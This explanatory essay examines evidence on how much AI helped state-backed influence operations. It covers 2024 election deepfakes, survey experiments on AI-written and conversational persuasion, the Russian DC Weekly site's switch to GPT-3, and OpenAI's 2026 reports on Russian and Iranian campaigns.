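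Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, told Parliament in January 2025 that the researchers had found no conclusive evidence that AI content meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. He gave two main reasons: there was little AI content compared with other material, such as false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. Election results are a limited measure, however, because propaganda can change many votes without changing the winner. Stockwell also described harms that vote counts would not show, such as deepfake pornography of female politicians and abuse of a real candidate whom people believed to be AI-generated.

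Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who had long argued that disinformation is harder to distribute than to produce, examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some candidates had used AI openly, for instance to translate a speech. For each of the other 39, they estimated that similar content made without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", such as misleadingly edited videos, were seven times as common as AI content in misinformation about the American election.

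Their best-known case was a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reported that the man who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. A voice actor would have cost more, but hardly enough to deter a political consultant. This reasoning doesn't apply to an operation like A2Z. A few hundred dollars is little to spend on one video, but paying people to run 150 accounts adds up. A database of notable cases will also miss most of what such accounts post, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that theirs might have many gaps.

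*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the shortage of deceptive deepfakes. Influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it for promotion, because deception carried legal and reputational risks. This would explain restraint among people with reputations to protect better than it explains the behaviour of foreign operators using fake accounts.

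### Whether little reach means little threat

The 2024 findings agree with each other, but they mostly concern operations that were caught. An AI company sees what its users ask for but often loses track of the text once they post it. OpenAI admitted it does not always know how people distribute its models' output. It also said its figures for Zero Zeno might be incomplete because Meta and X had already disabled many of the accounts.

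Open-weight models leave an even larger gap. After OpenAI banned A2Z, its known accounts stopped posting for weeks. Some resumed in late August, and a few of their posts appeared to have been generated by AI models other than OpenAI's.

Social media companies can fill part of this gap because they can see how far a post travels, regardless of which model wrote it. Meta's agreement with OpenAI is therefore more valuable than a second AI company's would have been. But Meta sees only its own services, and Clegg reported that several operations had shifted much of their activity to platforms with fewer safeguards. Fake videos about the American election, which US intelligence linked to Russia, appeared on X and Telegram instead. The Turing researchers wanted governments to require platforms to share data on disinformation campaigns (Stockwell, 2025, *Lessons Learned*).

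The operations that companies catch may also be the clumsy ones. The Atlantic Council (2024) thought it almost certain that some undiscovered operations had used AI or would use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 operations reach large audiences, and that investigators catch 10% of those and 80% of the rest. They would catch two successes and 64 failures, so only about 3% of the operations in their reports would have reached a large audience, compared with 20% of all operations.

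The bias could also run the other way, because a popular operation gives more people a chance to notice something odd. OpenAI began investigating a Rwandan network after researchers at Clemson University exposed it, and began investigating Stop News after reading a Meta report. If popularity makes detection more likely, the caught operations tend to have larger audiences than the rest. Nobody knows the detection rates for operations with large and small audiences, so the reports don't show which way the bias runs. They are better evidence against many hugely popular AI campaigns than against a few skilful ones.

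Disruption may explain some of the low numbers. OpenAI stopped Zero Zeno's campaign about the Indian election within 24 hours, and Meta removed several networks before they could build an audience. Spamouflage and Doppelganger are better tests because they had run for years, although companies kept removing their accounts. Meta alone had exposed more than 6,000 of Doppelganger's web domains since 2022. The low reach therefore shows how these operations did against active opposition, and an operation that faced less opposition might do better.

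Even without a comparison campaign that didn't use AI, AI can't have added more people to a campaign's audience than the campaign reached in total. The missing comparison is therefore unimportant for a network with a few dozen followers, but it would be needed to estimate AI's effect on a campaign with a million readers. This limit applies only to individual campaigns, and AI could still increase the total audience by making many more small campaigns affordable.

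Some operations don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations meant to go viral, but not those meant to build relationships or join a community. Stop News's partnerships may have been an attempt to do that. Other operations have only a handful of targets. Spamouflage used OpenAI's models to help fix the code of a website that published personal information about Chinese critics living abroad and called them traitors. The site could frighten these critics even if nobody else read it.

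## Whether low reach meant little effect: experiments and later campaigns

A small audience can still matter if the people in it change their minds. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta mostly counted followers, likes and replies, which are weak evidence of what readers came to believe. In survey experiments, researchers choose what each person reads and can measure belief directly.

### GPT-3 against real propaganda

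Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3 with human propagandists in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, a comparison missing from CSET's 2021 survey. They took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run for Iran or Russia. For each, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 then wrote three versions.

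In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the six topics. As a baseline, they also rated the main points of the other four without reading about them.

| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
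| GPT-3's articles, from a prompt edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, edited prompt and best of three on each topic | 52.7% |

With very little help, GPT-3 did almost as well as the original writers. Either discarding two articles or tidying the prompt made the remaining difference statistically insignificant.

The 52.7% figure is less reliable because the researchers used the survey results themselves to pick the best article on each topic. The highest of three scores is usually partly due to luck, and the original articles were not selected this way. A propagandist would also have to guess which version would do best, or pay for a test.

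Most respondents probably had no firm view on several of these claims, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. People accept an unfamiliar claim they have just read more easily than they give up an old opinion, which may be why Kreps and colleagues had found no change in views on immigration. The experiment also can't show how long the effect would have lasted, because the researchers told respondents at the end that the articles came from propaganda sources.

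The results also bear on cost. Sixteen of the 18 articles (89%) made the intended point. Musser estimated that using a model would break even when about 25% of its output was usable, though that estimate was for short posts.

### Persuasion by conversation

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

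GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. Goldstein's team counted the share of people who agreed, so the two sets of points are not comparable. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift, which partly addresses Musser's 2021 warning that nobody knew how long such effects would last.

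Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model persuasive:

- **Size.** Ten times as much computing in training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.
- **Training for persuasion.** A second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would move the person most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, level with an older version of GPT-4o.
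- **Personal information.** Tailoring the argument to the participant added less than half a point on average.
- **Facts.** Telling the model to supply facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, more than any other strategy they tried.

The small effect of tailoring supports the doubts that Simon and colleagues raised in 2023. The result for the small model is more worrying, because a propagandist could run such a model on a laptop. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, but that would be unlikely to deter a propagandist.

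The newest of those models date from the first half of 2025. A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was also more persuasive than skilled humans.

### From a paid reader to a social media feed

Hackenburg's participants were crowd-workers paid a fixed fee. Goldstein's team turned away people who failed an attention check and excluded anyone who finished the survey in under three minutes. These choices make sense for measuring how a text affects people who read it, but a propagandist can't make social network users pay attention.

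The number of people a post persuades is the number who have it in their feeds, times the share of them who read it, times the share of those readers who come to agree with it. Nearly all participants in the experiments read the text, so the experiments measure the last share. It was about 0.19 for GPT-3's articles in Goldstein, Chao and colleagues' survey. The most popular account OpenAI found on X in the pro-Azerbaijan network A2Z had 222 followers. Such an article would have persuaded about 42 of them if they had all read it, and about two if one in 20 had.

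Better writing can't raise that number much. Using the edited prompt and the best of three articles increased *d* only from 0.19 to 0.28, a factor of about 1.5, and conversation was more persuasive than a written message by a similar factor. The audiences in the 2024 threat reports ranged from ten followers to 3.4 million. An operation with almost no readers therefore gains far more by reaching more people than by being more persuasive.

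Conversation might also raise *r*. Hackenburg's participants could have left after two exchanges and still been paid, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges, or nine minutes. Many people seem happy to keep arguing about politics with a machine once they have started. The experiment didn't test whether a fake account could get a stranger to start a conversation. It also didn't include other users who might object, whereas Facebook users had replied to the Israeli company STOIC's comments by calling them propaganda.

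### A Russian site before and after AI

One real campaign switched to AI on a date that researchers could identify. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, a separate paper from the similarly titled study of influencers and political consultants. The campaign, a Russian influence operation, ran DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles word for word, mostly from the partisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that date, it used GPT-3 to rewrite articles, mainly from Fox News and Russian state media. One article from the first day included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

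After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The researchers used the busier part of the earlier period as their baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated AI's effect.

This is the best field evidence on output, but nobody outside the operation knows what it spent, and the operation may have changed in other ways at the same time. Copying and pasting takes very little work, so easier writing probably doesn't explain the increase. AI may have saved more labour in choosing what to publish, because the operators also had a model score candidate stories for importance.

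Wack and colleagues concluded that the range of topics had widened too. They fitted a statistical model that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics with shares *p*₁ to *p*₂₈, and calculated each mixture's entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ. Entropy is zero if an article covers only one topic and rises as the mixture becomes more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which they describe as almost double, though it is closer to 1.5 times.

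That average measures how many subjects each article mixed, so it is a poor guide to the variety of the whole site. A hundred articles, each on a different single subject, would score zero. The change in sources is more convincing. Before it used AI, DC Weekly relied on outlets that already had the slant it wanted. AI let it add that slant to mainstream reports and translated Russian ones.

To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch to AI and ten published after. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the articles' main points. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the website equally credible whichever period the articles came from. Since the older articles were copied from other outlets, the AI versions were about as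 persuasive as professional partisan writing.

DC Weekly also reached many people, months before OpenAI's first report on influence operations. It helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated that story on social media, among them members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues did not rate the operation on the Breakout Scale, but repetition by politicians defines Category 5. They thought the rewritten news served mainly to make the site look real, while the stories that spread were carefully made fabrications. Their study can't show how much the rewritten news helped.

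### Whether copied text disappeared

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues had predicted in 2023 the kind of switch DC Weekly made from copying articles to rewriting them. When Wack and colleagues searched for phrases from the rewritten articles, they found no matches. They could still trace many of the articles to their originals, which had the same facts, quotations and pictures. The operators' prompts also sometimes appeared in the published text.

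Copying a message saves effort and can also make it more believable. People tend to judge a claim as truer when they have seen it before, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes campaigns that exploit this by posting one message from many accounts. A language model could reword the claim each time.

*Amplification to Synthesis* (Cho and Yoon, 2026) looked for such a change by comparing posts on X from the evenings of two presidential debates, one in 2016 and one in 2024. The study grouped posts with similar meanings and measured the overlap in wording within each group using the Jaccard score, which is the number of words two posts share divided by the number of different words in the two combined. Two ten-word posts that share five words score 5/15, or 0.33. The average score fell from 0.99 in 2016 to 0.27 in 2024.

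Cho and Yoon warn that they cannot attribute the change to AI. A bigger problem is that the 2016 posts came from known Russian troll accounts, while the 2024 posts came from a general collection of election posts compiled at the University of Southern California. *A Public Dataset Tracking Social Media Discourse* (Balasubramanian, Zou and colleagues, 2024) almost certainly describes the same collection, made up of public posts containing words such as "Biden" or "MAGA". One of the 2024 groups consists of posts about Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris, which news outlets and ordinary users would naturally word differently.

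Retweets, which are identical by definition, distort the comparison further. They made up 40% of the 2016 posts but only 0.01% of the 2024 posts, perhaps because the Southern California team sometimes needed a separate search to collect them. Because the study compares Russian trolls with the general public, it can't show whether the trolls stopped copying.

At least one recent operation did not stop. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI checked 36 articles on the website of the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel, and found that 34 were copies. Some carried the wrong author's name, including an article on migration attributed to an Australian professor of food science.

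### The campaigns of 2026

For most of 2026, the campaigns OpenAI reported did not appear to reach large audiences. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two campaigns from China. The operators of one posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. The other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no engagement, and it placed the activity in Category 1.

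The Burke Institute, which OpenAI reported in August, did somewhat better. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category 3. Posts promoting the institute got few views, but a group of Telegram channels connected with the operators generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. It is hard to credit AI with those followers. One operator used ChatGPT to write posts for a German channel, but for the other channels OpenAI mentioned using it only for logos and summaries in Russian.

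On 8 October OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which gave two operations much higher ratings: 5 for Dark Clark, a Russian operation, and 4 for Bogus Bylines, an Iranian one. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) states that these were the first influence campaigns OpenAI had reported as high-impact.

Dark Clark mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It was named after Mia Clark, the invented head of a front organisation called the Social Research Center. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this. In Ecuador, the outlet Lupa Media reported on a video with the false claim that the government was using shell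 companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. Johnson attributes the high rating to such denials and fact-checks.

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) gives a different reason that better fits the definition of Category 5. The operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

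Both reports show stories spreading well beyond the operators' own accounts, but neither includes figures for how many people read or believed them. A government may deny a rumour because it has spread widely, or because an official wants to stop it early. There is also some doubt about whether the operators tricked the schools, because that claim comes from what they told their superiors, and OpenAI found that they had taken credit for other events they had nothing to do with.

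Bogus Bylines got its rating of 4 because its articles appeared in the media. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The articles often drew few comments or reactions, and the operation's social media comments did no better. Middle East Monitor published at least 21 of the articles, but some placements meant less. Another persona posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos that anyone can join and that staff do not review in advance.

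### What AI contributed

The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and NPR reported that fake material was a minority of the work. The Social Research Center's publications seem to have been largely original research by people in Latin America who did not know they were working for Russians. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues had expected that language models would save propagandists from having to plagiarise articles or hire unwitting writers. But in 2026 the Burke Institute was still plagiarising articles, and the operation that OpenAI rated highest was still hiring unwitting writers.

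AI helped produce some of the material that spread. Antoniuk reported that the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The Bolivian denial was a response to fake audio. But a person could easily have written a short script, and the recording probably succeeded more because it appeared during protests than because ChatGPT saved effort on the script.

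The Iranian case is better evidence that AI can help propaganda reach people. The operation used ChatGPT to polish its long articles and write pitches to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University and worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that this made the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier. If so, AI helped the articles get past editors, who can give propagandists an audience that a new fake account lacks. Linvill's judgement is plausible, but it rests on his expertise rather than a comparison. Russian military intelligence had got outlets to reprint articles by invented journalists before such models existed, and nobody has published how many of the Iranian pitches editors rejected.

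The Iranian operators also did not use AI to flood the media. Their almost 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026 amount to six or seven a month, which one person could write. OpenAI, quoted by Antoniuk, said both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

Using ChatGPT also exposed the Russian operators. Their reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, which helped OpenAI conclude that the operators controlled the Social Research Center. Linvill thought the shortcut had helped to get them caught. Running an open-weight model themselves would have avoided that risk, and OpenAI noted in June that China's strategy for such operations emphasises locally run Chinese models.
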